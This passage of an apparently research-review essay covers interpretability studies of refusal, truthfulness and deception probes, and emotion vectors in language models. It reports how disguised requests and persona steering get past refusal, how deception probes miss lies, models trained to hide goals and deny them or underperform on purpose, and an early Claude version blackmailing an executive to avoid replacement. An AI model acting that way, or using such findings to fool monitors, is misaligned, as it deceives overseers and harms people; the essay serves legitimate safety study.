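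They then trained the models to activate both directions together. The training penalized the models when a harmful request's similarity to either direction fell below a set margin, or when a harmless request's similarity rose above zero. This gives refusal a fixed zero point, which the usual method lacks. In both models, the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak fell to less than a quarter of its original level, and the models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Because the training also included written refusals, the link between the directions may not account for the whole improvement.

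### A request recognized too late

Lindsey and colleagues traced one case of delayed recognition almost token by token. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku directly how to make a weapon, features for the weapon and its manufacture activated features for harmful requests, and the model refused. When the user instead disguised the weapon's name, the model assembled the word from separate fragments and began its reply with it. Nothing in the attribution graph combined the fragments into the concept of the weapon before the word appeared, so nothing triggered a refusal.

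Once the word was in the text, a refusal still did not follow. The researchers looked for features related to harmful requests or refusal and compared their strength with that on the direct request:

| Where in the conversation | Features | Strength relative to the direct request |
|---|---|---|
| just before the reply | two related to harmful requests or refusal | about 2% |
| just before the reply | one often tied to refusal, but less specific | about 30% |
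| at the weapon's name in the reply | two related to harmful requests or refusal | about 10% and 30% |
| after the model restated the request | two for making the weapon | about 80% |

A tally that treats any feature above zero as active would count all of these candidates, but refusal depended on whether they were active strongly enough.

The model seems not to have refused at first because it had not connected the weapon with the request to make it. It represented both, but features for the combination became active only when it restated the request in its own words. To test this, the researchers activated one of those features at the weapon's name, at ten times the strength it later reached. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general had far less effect, raising the probability of a refusal to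 6% at most.

Recognition did not stop the reply at once. Just after the restatement, the probability of a refusal was only about 5%, because the model had begun a sentence and was likely to continue it. It refused at the start of the next sentence. The graphs don't fully explain this, because they show what active features do but not why others stay inactive. This is also one prompt in one model, although Chua and colleagues found late recognition across many jailbreaks.

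### Declining as the starting state

When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues plain text about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and the sport he plays, it makes up an answer: pickleball. Asked the same thing in a chat, it apologizes and says that it has no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the difference to "can't answer" features, which are active when the Assistant lacks information or disputes a question's premise. On their account, the circuit works as follows:

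1. Features that are active in chats generally activate the "can't answer" features.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further.
3. If the name is familiar, features for that person activate "known answer" features, and these inhibit both the "can't answer" and the "unknown name" features.
4. If the "can't answer" features remain strong, they promote an apology. Otherwise, features for the subject of the question determine the answer.

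With Michael Jordan's name in the question, the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and the model answered "Basketball".

Being on by default is different from being always on. In an invented example, suppose that the chat format adds 3 to a "can't answer" feature, an unfamiliar name adds 2, and a known answer subtracts 6:

| | Total input | "Can't answer" feature |
|---|---|---|
| chat, unfamiliar name | 3 + 2 = 5 | active |
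| chat, no name or known answer | 3 | active |
| chat, known answer | 3 − 6 = −3 | inactive |

The feature receives the same input from the chat format in every chat, but it is not always active. It could be inactive throughout a collection of questions about famous people, and a researcher counting active tokens would then classify it as triggered by ignorance. The default is a property of the connections between features, and Lindsey and colleagues inferred it from those connections in a few prompts. They did not measure the feature's activity over a hundred chats, as they did for the reward-model-bias features.

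The results of their interventions mostly supported this account. When they strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The circuit they identified is probably only part of the mechanism.

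The same circuit may explain some made-up answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, although the model did not have a correct answer ready. When the researchers inhibited those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers. The circuit apparently uses familiarity with a name as a signal that the model knows the answer, which is often but not always correct.

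The two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore fail in opposite ways:

| | Harmful request | Question the model may not know |
|---|---|---|
| What recognition does | activates refusal | inhibits "can't answer" features |
| If the model fails to recognize something | it gives harmful help | it declines needlessly |
| If the model recognizes something by mistake | it refuses a harmless request | it makes up an answer |

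Declining by default protects a model against questions that its training never covered. When refusal has to be triggered, the model is protected against a new kind of harmful request only if it can connect the request to a danger it already represents.

### Features for known and unknown names

Other models contain parts of this mechanism. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for SAE latents that respond to whether Gemma 2 has information about a basketball player, film, city or song. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Each latent then received a score:

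separation score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

For latents that respond to known names, the subtraction is reversed. To find general latents, the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. The top-ranked latents were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the invented player Wilson Brown and the nonexistent film *20 Angry Men*.

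Steering with the unknown-name latent made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the latent's direction from the model greatly reduced such refusals. Steering with the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker. The added steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-name latent interferes with the attention heads that normally retrieve facts about a name.

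The latents came from SAEs trained on the base model, so the model could probably tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones before chat training linked this ability to declining. This supports the recognition step in Haiku's circuit, but not the claim that declining is the default. To keep the focus on names, the search excluded any latent active on more than 2% of random tokens. This filter might have removed a feature that was active throughout chats, and such a feature would have scored low anyway because it would be equally active for both kinds of name.

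### Models that guess by default

Not every model refuses by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts from before the end of the training data, and 488 about later events. The model answered about two thirds of the obscure questions wrongly but declined none of them. All 147 refusals were on questions about later events, nearly all of which mentioned a year. The model seems to guess by default and to refuse when there is a sign that the question is too recent.

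That sign did not always lead to a refusal, since the model also gave 246 wrong answers about later events. A probe on activations just before the reply was 7.4 percentage points more accurate at distinguishing refusals from wrong answers than the best classifier based on features of the question. The activations therefore contained information about the coming refusal beyond that sign. Kazei found no distinct latent for making up an answer, which fits the view that the model makes one up unless something stops it.

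Kazei also used three methods to find a direction for these refusals. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing activations along any of them turned most wrong answers into replies that opened like a refusal. Only about a third of those replies became actual refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing any activations, produced the same proportion of actual refusals. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. These directions seem to control how a reply begins more than whether the model has the knowledge, much as Zhao and colleagues suggested for refusals of harmful requests.

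Post-training may determine which default a model has. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to avoid guessing when it speaks as the Assistant. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions the model answered confidently but wrongly, and to reduce made-up answers, Gemma 2's developers used training data that encouraged refusals. None of these studies compared otherwise identical models with and without such training. Qwen3-1.7B is also much smaller than most chat assistants, so its size may affect its default too.

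### Refusal under a different persona

Even when the input contains a trigger, refusal may depend on the character the model is playing. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed a compliant-persona direction by comparing activations when a system prompt called for full, direct answers with activations when it called for evasion. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests:

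| Condition in Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Gave harmful help | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| no steering | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| compliant persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

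Most of the steered replies were neither refusals nor harmful help, so the drop in refusals overstates the rise in harmful help. Many of these replies were incoherent or off topic, although the same steering left replies to 50 harmless questions coherent. In Qwen, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%, and removing the persona at layer 20 restored them to 67.1%.

The recovery to 96.8% is less informative than it looks, because the researchers removed the direction at the same layer where they had added it. For a persona direction *v* of length one, adding it with strength *α* and then removing everything along it gives

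*h* + *αv* → *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The strength *α* cancels out, so the model continues as if nobody had added the persona. The step also removes any part of the original activation along *v*. Since the model still refused, refusal does not seem to depend on that part at layer 20. The results at layers 22 and 24 are better evidence of what the added persona does, because it had passed through more layers by then. Removing its direction there still restored many refusals, while removing a random direction at layer 22 did not.

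Zhong and Li argue that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in late layers without stopping the model from computing it. As evidence, they report that adding the refusal direction alongside the persona in Llama left refusals at 2.6% when added at layer 14 but raised them to 65.5% when added at layers 22 and 24. The layer 14 result is hard to interpret because the main classification counted 95.8% of the replies as harmful help, while a separate judge found almost no harmful information in them. Late suppression is consistent with the persona jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues studied, in which the harmfulness direction stayed active but the refusal direction did not.

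The refusal direction was nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, the direction from role-played characters to the default Assistant, although a safeguard that depends on persona might be expected to lie along it. At layer 20, the refusal direction's cosine similarity with the axis was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. The compliant persona was also nearly perpendicular to the axis, with cosine similarities of 0.100 and 0.127.

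Refusal could still depend on the Assistant despite these small values. The harmful and harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction all go to the same default Assistant, so the subtraction cancels anything the Assistant contributes equally to both. The refusal direction would then be nearly perpendicular to the axis even if refusal required the Assistant to be present. Later layers can also combine two perpendicular directions, so that one determines whether the other has any effect.

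The compliant persona overlaps more with refusal itself, at −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. This may be partly because several of the contrasting system prompts told the model to refuse, so subtracting their activations built some opposition to refusal into the persona direction. The overlap is too small for the two directions to be simple opposites, but a strong enough push along the persona direction would still subtract some refusal directly. Comparing personas that differ in character but receive no instructions about refusing would separate these effects. Zhong and Li tested only two models, both with fewer than nine billion parameters, and identified a direction that can suppress refusal but not the circuit through which it does so.

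## Honesty: tracking truth, intending to deceive, and being an honest speaker

A refusal is visible in the reply, but a lie can use the same words as an honest answer. For example, "I don't know" is a lie if the model has the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for honesty in the model's activations, where an "honesty feature" can mean a feature for tracking truth, intending to deceive, or being an honest speaker.

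A truth feature represents whether a statement is true, or at least whether the model takes it to be true. A deception feature represents that the model is currently misleading someone. A disposition to be honest is a trait of the speaker that would be present even when there is nothing to lie about. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a work of philosophy, points out that a speaker who makes an honest mistake says something false but is still honest. A speaker can also mislead people using only true statements.

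A signal can also mislead without any intention to deceive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, contrast a stick insect, whose body fools predators, with a poker player, who bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably acting on a learned reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

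The three kinds of feature should behave differently on unrelated input, such as a chat about soup:

| Feature | Correct answer | Honest mistake | Lie | Chat about soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | "true" | "true" | "false" | changes from claim to claim |
| deception | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| honest disposition | active | active | weakened or overruled | active |

Of the three, only a feature for being an honest speaker would always be active. A feature that tracks truth might be in use whenever the text makes a claim, but its value would depend on the claim. A feature for intending to deceive would become active only when something triggered it.

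### Training and testing truth probes

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on short statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They record the activation at the final token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average activation *μ* of all the training statements and fit the weights *w*:

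probability that the statement is true = *σ*(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The usual score for such a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher value than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

A probe can score well on statements like its training data by using their wording, so the important test is whether it transfers to other statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained early truth classifiers in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these failed on negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark then reported linear directions that transferred between topics. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked that result against a classifier given only the wording. After training on number comparisons, the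 wording classifier scored 0.49 on Spanish translations and the activation probes scored 0.97. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.07 on "smaller than" statements in a 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Such reversals depend partly on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on similar statements, but up to layer 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. The activations at those layers mostly reflected a mixture of truth and the presence of "not". In the middle layers, truth and negation became separable, and the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list are in Germany, truth became readable only in later layers.

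Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more widely in Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But it did little better than guessing, scoring about 0.55, when the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together worked on all of them, so a general direction exists even though training on one kind doesn't find it. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still describes transfer between datasets as challenging, but also cites evidence that joint training helps.

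The general truth direction seems to do little to make the model truthful. When Ying and colleagues steered along it, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly, whereas directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened that preference. A truth feature is a poor candidate for a disposition to be honest anyway, because a liar also has to track what is true.

Post-training changed how these features relate to one another. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the flattering answers in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues suggest this change may help explain why chat models flatter users more than base models do.

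### From truth to deception

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each training example pairs an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person with a factual statement, inserted as the model's reply. The reply has the same wording under both instructions. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the statement true or false. It learns to predict which instruction the model received.

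Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on the model's own replies in settings where it had a reason to deceive. In one it concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on such tests.

Using the probe as an alarm requires a cutoff. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which averages the probe's score over each reply and sets the cutoff so that 1% of replies in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, exceed it. Like activation density, this 1% is a rate of activity on unrelated inputs, but researchers choose it in advance instead of measuring it. It therefore doesn't show how quiet the feature is on ordinary chats. The informative number is the share of lies that exceed the cutoff.

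Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the cutoff using the scores of individual tokens pooled from all the chats, rather than the average score of each reply. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

Pooling tokens across replies can make a cutoff too low. Suppose that 98 ordinary replies have 100 tokens each and low scores, while two have five tokens each and high scores. The high scores belong to 2% of the replies but only 10 of the 9,810 tokens, or 0.1%. If the cutoff is set so that 1% of all tokens exceed it, it falls among the low scores, and both short replies trigger false alarms.

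### When deception is rare

Even a correctly calibrated alarm is mostly wrong if deception is rare. If *p* is the share of replies that are deceptive, *d* the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With the corrected catch rate of 73.2% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100,000 replies would give the following:

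| Deceptive replies | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 732 | 990 | 43% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 73 | 999 | 7% |
| 10 (1 in 10,000) | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |

If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, about 14 in every 15 of the probe's alarms are false. Catching every lie would barely help, because honest replies trigger nearly all the alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 7% to 42%, provided the probe still caught as many lies.

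A stricter cutoff usually catches fewer cases of deception. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of AI agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. With a cutoff that 2% of neutral turns exceeded, it caught 56.8% of the runs containing falsification. With a cutoff that only 1% exceeded, it caught 18.9%. The AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including many that would flag too much ordinary text to be usable.

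The 1% false-alarm rate also holds only for text that resembles Alpaca. Natarajan and colleagues found that the original probe flagged many harmless examples of fiction as deceptive. A service whose users write a lot of stories could therefore have far more false alarms than the calibration suggests.

### What deception probes respond to

On one set of lies told under pressure, the original method scored 0.374 in Gemma 2 9B, which is worse than guessing. In one error, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The model was playing a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to a truthful answer where the role called for a lie.

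Researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive and that there are several kinds of such intention, so they recommend a separate probe for each.

Another explanation is that the probes detect the instruction rather than an intention to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this with inserted replies that made no relevant claim, so the model was neither lying nor telling the truth. Probes could still distinguish the two instructions. The large effect of wording fits both explanations equally well.

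von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from obedience in another way. They had models answer questions as the default assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, the correct answer always broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer always followed it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

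| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| true and false statements in chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| the same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the first three probes had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. In ordinary training data, a truthful assistant is usually also obedient, so a probe can't learn to distinguish the two. To avoid this, the researchers trained the probe in the bottom row on additional examples where the system prompt instructs the model to give a wrong answer. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore expected. Its result with the characters is more informative, because its training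 data included no characters of that kind.

So while Llama plays a flat-earther, its activations still show which answer is correct, much as some of the Assistant's latents stay active during role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes. However, they kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the experiment can't separate the assistant's beliefs from the facts.

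These were also single questions, and a longer conversation may change what the model represents as true. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mostly affected information relevant to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed the same. A false statement late in such a conversation might contradict what the model represented as true at the start but match what it represents as true by then. It is unclear whether such a statement should count as a lie.

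### Lies that raise no alarm

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that probes trained on pairs of instructions performed close to chance on most of the benchmark's seven datasets when the cutoff was set to flag 1% of Alpaca replies.

In the hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although they have shown elsewhere that they know it. In Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe at layer 20 scored 0.12, so it usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. A probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked them well but still flagged none of the lies, because a lie can score higher than every honest denial and still be below a cutoff set on ordinary chats. Whether the deception feature "fired" during these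 lies therefore depends on whether one compares their scores with those of honest denials or with the cutoff.

A high ranking score on this dataset can also be misleading. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so checking whether the reply denies knowing scores 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest denials with identical wording. Directions from deceptive role-play to honest role-play mostly stopped working, because they had been detecting the wording of the denial.

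Another direction did better. The researchers gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and inserted the same denial after each. The direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. This direction represents whether the model knows the answer rather than whether it is being deceptive. Combined with the words of the reply, that can be enough to identify a lie, so a model could lie without having any one feature for lying.

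Cooney and colleagues studied models trained to lie. They point out that such a model may have learned only to produce certain false sentences, without believing otherwise. To reduce this doubt, they trained 13 models that state the hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One treats the user as a woman when translating into French but claims not to know the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill method's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from the cutoff for flagging a lie.

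Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results on seven of the same kinds of model and one of their own. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 varied transcripts. In half of these, the model makes a statement it should know is false, for example because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. To test a reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", inserted the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and subtracted one probe score from the other. On five of the eight models, the probes distinguished lies about a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995.

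The probes may have been unnecessary for this. Comparing how likely the model was to answer "Yes" or "No" worked about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the most complex probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that false alarms remain a concern for real use.

Their own model gives the clearest evidence on persistence. It steers users towards an invented cloud provider only when the system prompt marks them as business customers, and it denies doing so. With a cutoff that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the lies told to business customers, but it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free-tier users. Training had kept the model close to its original behavior for free-tier users, and the researchers suggest that the persona active with them might be said to believe its denial.

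The deception signal in this model therefore depends on a trigger in the context, and the model's knowledge of the secret may too. Another model, trained to do badly at mathematics, fits the same pattern. The score for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior. An auditor who tests a model in the wrong context could find nothing, even with an accurate probe.

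### Latents labeled as deception

SAE latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" seem to offer a more direct test, because they don't require training a probe. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at such latents while models lied in a game. The prompt describes earlier rounds, in which the model has secretly become the leader of one side. The other players then ask which side it is on, and lying gives it a better chance of winning. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

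In a Gemma model, the latents labeled for deception, manipulation and political falsehoods were inactive during most of the lies. Only one relevant latent, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Llama 3.3 70B also kept lying when the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, even though turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas.

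The labels may be the problem, since there is no obvious reason to expect a latent labeled for its activity on stories about betrayal to be active when the model misstates its own side in a game. The model could represent deception as a subject separately from its own deception. The game may also count more as role-play than as deception. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and some models played only two rounds of trials.

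The failure to steer is weaker evidence than it seems. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it, so a feature may represent a lie without causing it.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. On 149 prompts about insider trading, the overall pattern of latents separated replies where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But the latents that differed most between the two groups, in a smaller Llama model, concerned quantities, securities regulation and trade execution. These differences may reflect only that one group of replies contained a trade.

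### Looking for an honest default

None of these studies reports an honesty feature that is active throughout ordinary truthful answers, and no other published work seems to. This doesn't show that models lack one, because the usual methods could not have found it.

Training on honest and dishonest text finds what differs between them. As explained earlier, anything with the same value in both cancels out. A disposition that weakens when the model lies would survive the subtraction, but would then look just like a deception feature. Suppose that researchers measure a projection on which higher values mean more honest:

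| What the model has | Ordinary answers | Lies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| honesty that is on by default and switches off for lies | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| deception that switches on for lies | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| honesty that stays on even during lies | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The first two models give the same direction and equally accurate probes, although the feature is always on in one and triggered in the other. The third gives no direction. The values for ordinary answers would distinguish the first two models only if zero had a fixed meaning, which the calibration removes. Natarajan and colleagues subtract the median score on Alpaca, which places ordinary chats at zero whatever the model represents there. Hollinsworth and colleagues score the difference between "Yes" and "No" after the same conversation, which removes whatever the two answers have in common.

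The honest half of the training data doesn't represent the model's default behavior either. Instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person may activate features that are inactive when it answers an ordinary question.

A search for an honest default would need a different comparison. Researchers could compare the Assistant's truthful answers with equally true statements in plain text, such as an encyclopedia article. But the difference would also include everything else about being an assistant, such as politeness and the chat format. To isolate honesty, they could ablate each candidate feature and check whether the model lies more often when it has a reason to, without changes in its knowledge or manner.

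## How a disposition can last without a feature that stays on

A model can reliably behave honestly or stay in character without having a feature for honesty or for the character active on every token. It can use what it computed for earlier tokens, and its weights stay the same whether or not a given input uses them.

### Fetching instead of holding

The residual stream at a new token starts from that token alone. Earlier computation can reach it only through attention or through the words the model has already written. So even when a feature is active on every token, the model has to rebuild it each time. A lasting state differs from an occasional one in how often the model rebuilds the feature.

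Besides the key that attention matches against the current query, each token has a value, which is the vector it passes on. In simplified form, the match determines each token's share of the attention:

share of attention on a token = *e*^(*q* · *k*) ÷ sum of *e*^(*q* · *k*) over all tokens so far

Suppose that one token in a 1,000-token text holds a record of the user's anger. If its key scores 10 against a later query and all other keys score 0, that token receives 96% of the attention. If its key also scores 0, it receives 0.1%, and the anger is almost absent from the current activation. The record is still there, though, and the next query may retrieve it.

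In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced such a process in Llama 3 70B. The model read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answered a question about what one character believes is in a container. According to the paper, the model numbers the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance and stores the matching numbers together at the token for each drink. When the question arrives, the model forms a pointer to the right drink, and attention retrieves that drink's name.

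To test this, they used 80 pairs of stories and copied the activation at the last token from the second story into the model's run on the original. In one pair, the correct answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. Copying the activation after layer 56 changed the model's answer to "tea", so by then the activation contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was correct for neither story. At those layers the activation held only a pointer to a drink's position, and the model answered with the drink at that position in the original story.

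Prakash and colleagues suggest that training would favor this arrangement because a model processes a story before the questions about it appear. Storing information where later tokens can access it helps the model answer whichever questions follow.

A model's weights can carry a trait from one chat to the next, but a record at an earlier token cannot, because it lasts only as long as that token remains in the context. In an invented example, a feature's strength is the first entry of the activation minus 5, or zero if that is negative. The activation (3, 4) gives 0 and (7, 4) gives 2 under the same rule. Similarly, the connection from harm features to refusal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku exists during a chat about soup, but it has no effect because the harm features are inactive.

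| What lasts | For how long | What a recording shows at an unrelated token |
|---|---|---|
| activity of a feature | while the model keeps rebuilding it | the feature is active |
| a record at an earlier token | while that token is in the context | little or nothing |
| a connection in the weights | until further training | nothing |

The last two mechanisms can work together. The chat-format tokens occur in every chat, so the weights could produce the same information at those tokens each time, and the model could retrieve it at later tokens when needed.

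### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct test of whether a model keeps a lasting state concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents them, without claiming that the model feels anything. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, under instructions never to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards:

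emotion vector = average for stories about one emotion − average across all emotions

They then removed the directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary most. Because each vector is a difference of averages, it omits anything that all the stories share.

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the current token. When an excited user wrote to the model, the "happy" vector was active on both the message and the reply, while the "calm" vector was active only on the reply. A more systematic test of the difference between speakers used eight user messages that call for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, the user has just put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Activity at the end of the user's statement was barely correlated with activity at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply (*r* = 0.11).

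The emotional content of the reply's first 20 tokens also correlated more strongly with activity at the colon (0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's statement (0.59). The model seems to prepare the tone of its reply at the colon instead of carrying over the user's mood. However, this result comes from only eight messages, and the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all of them, which could account for some of the higher correlation.

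Some context does carry over. In another test, a user says their marriage has been going really well in one version and really badly in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same neutral words. In late layers, the "happy" vector differed slightly between the versions throughout the description of the party, and much more at the colon, where the model had to decide how to respond.

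The closest test of retrieval used 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion, a second person feels another, and a later sentence mentions both again. When that sentence mentioned the calm person, for example, the "calm" vector became active again in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. This is what we would expect if attention fetched each person's emotion from earlier in the text. But this evidence is correlational, unlike the evidence from copying activations in Llama.

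The researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Both sets were much the same when the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with two people with ordinary names, so these vectors are not specific to the Assistant.

### Brief activity with large effects

A vector that is active only briefly can still matter for safety. In one test, the model plays an AI assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the usual length of an activation, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%.

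Without steering, the vector's activity rises and falls. In a programming task with tests that no honest solution could pass, it rose as attempts failed and fell once the model had passed the tests with a shortcut. Steering keeps its activity high for the whole run, which does not seem to happen naturally, so the blackmail rates under steering may not reflect the effect of shorter bursts.

Post-training also shifted the model's emotional tendencies in a similar way across chats. Sofroniew and colleagues compared activity at the colon before and after post-training, on neutral and emotionally charged questions. "Brooding" and "reflective" went up, while "playful" and "enthusiastic" went down. The pattern of changes was nearly the same for both kinds of question (*r* = 0.90), though the changes were somewhat larger for the charged ones. Because the measurement covers only one token in each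 chat, it doesn't show whether the shift persists across tokens.

### The search for a lasting emotion

Because the story-based vectors were so local, Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a probe that would show a speaker's emotion on every token, whether or not it mattered at that moment. They built five kinds of dialogue. Each begins with a preamble describing how a speaker feels, and the kinds differ in how the speaker's words relate to that feeling. They trained one classifier on the speaker's turns from all five kinds to choose between 15 emotions, and held back 10% of the data for testing. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

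| What the speaker does after the preamble | Accuracy on held-back dialogues |
|---|---|
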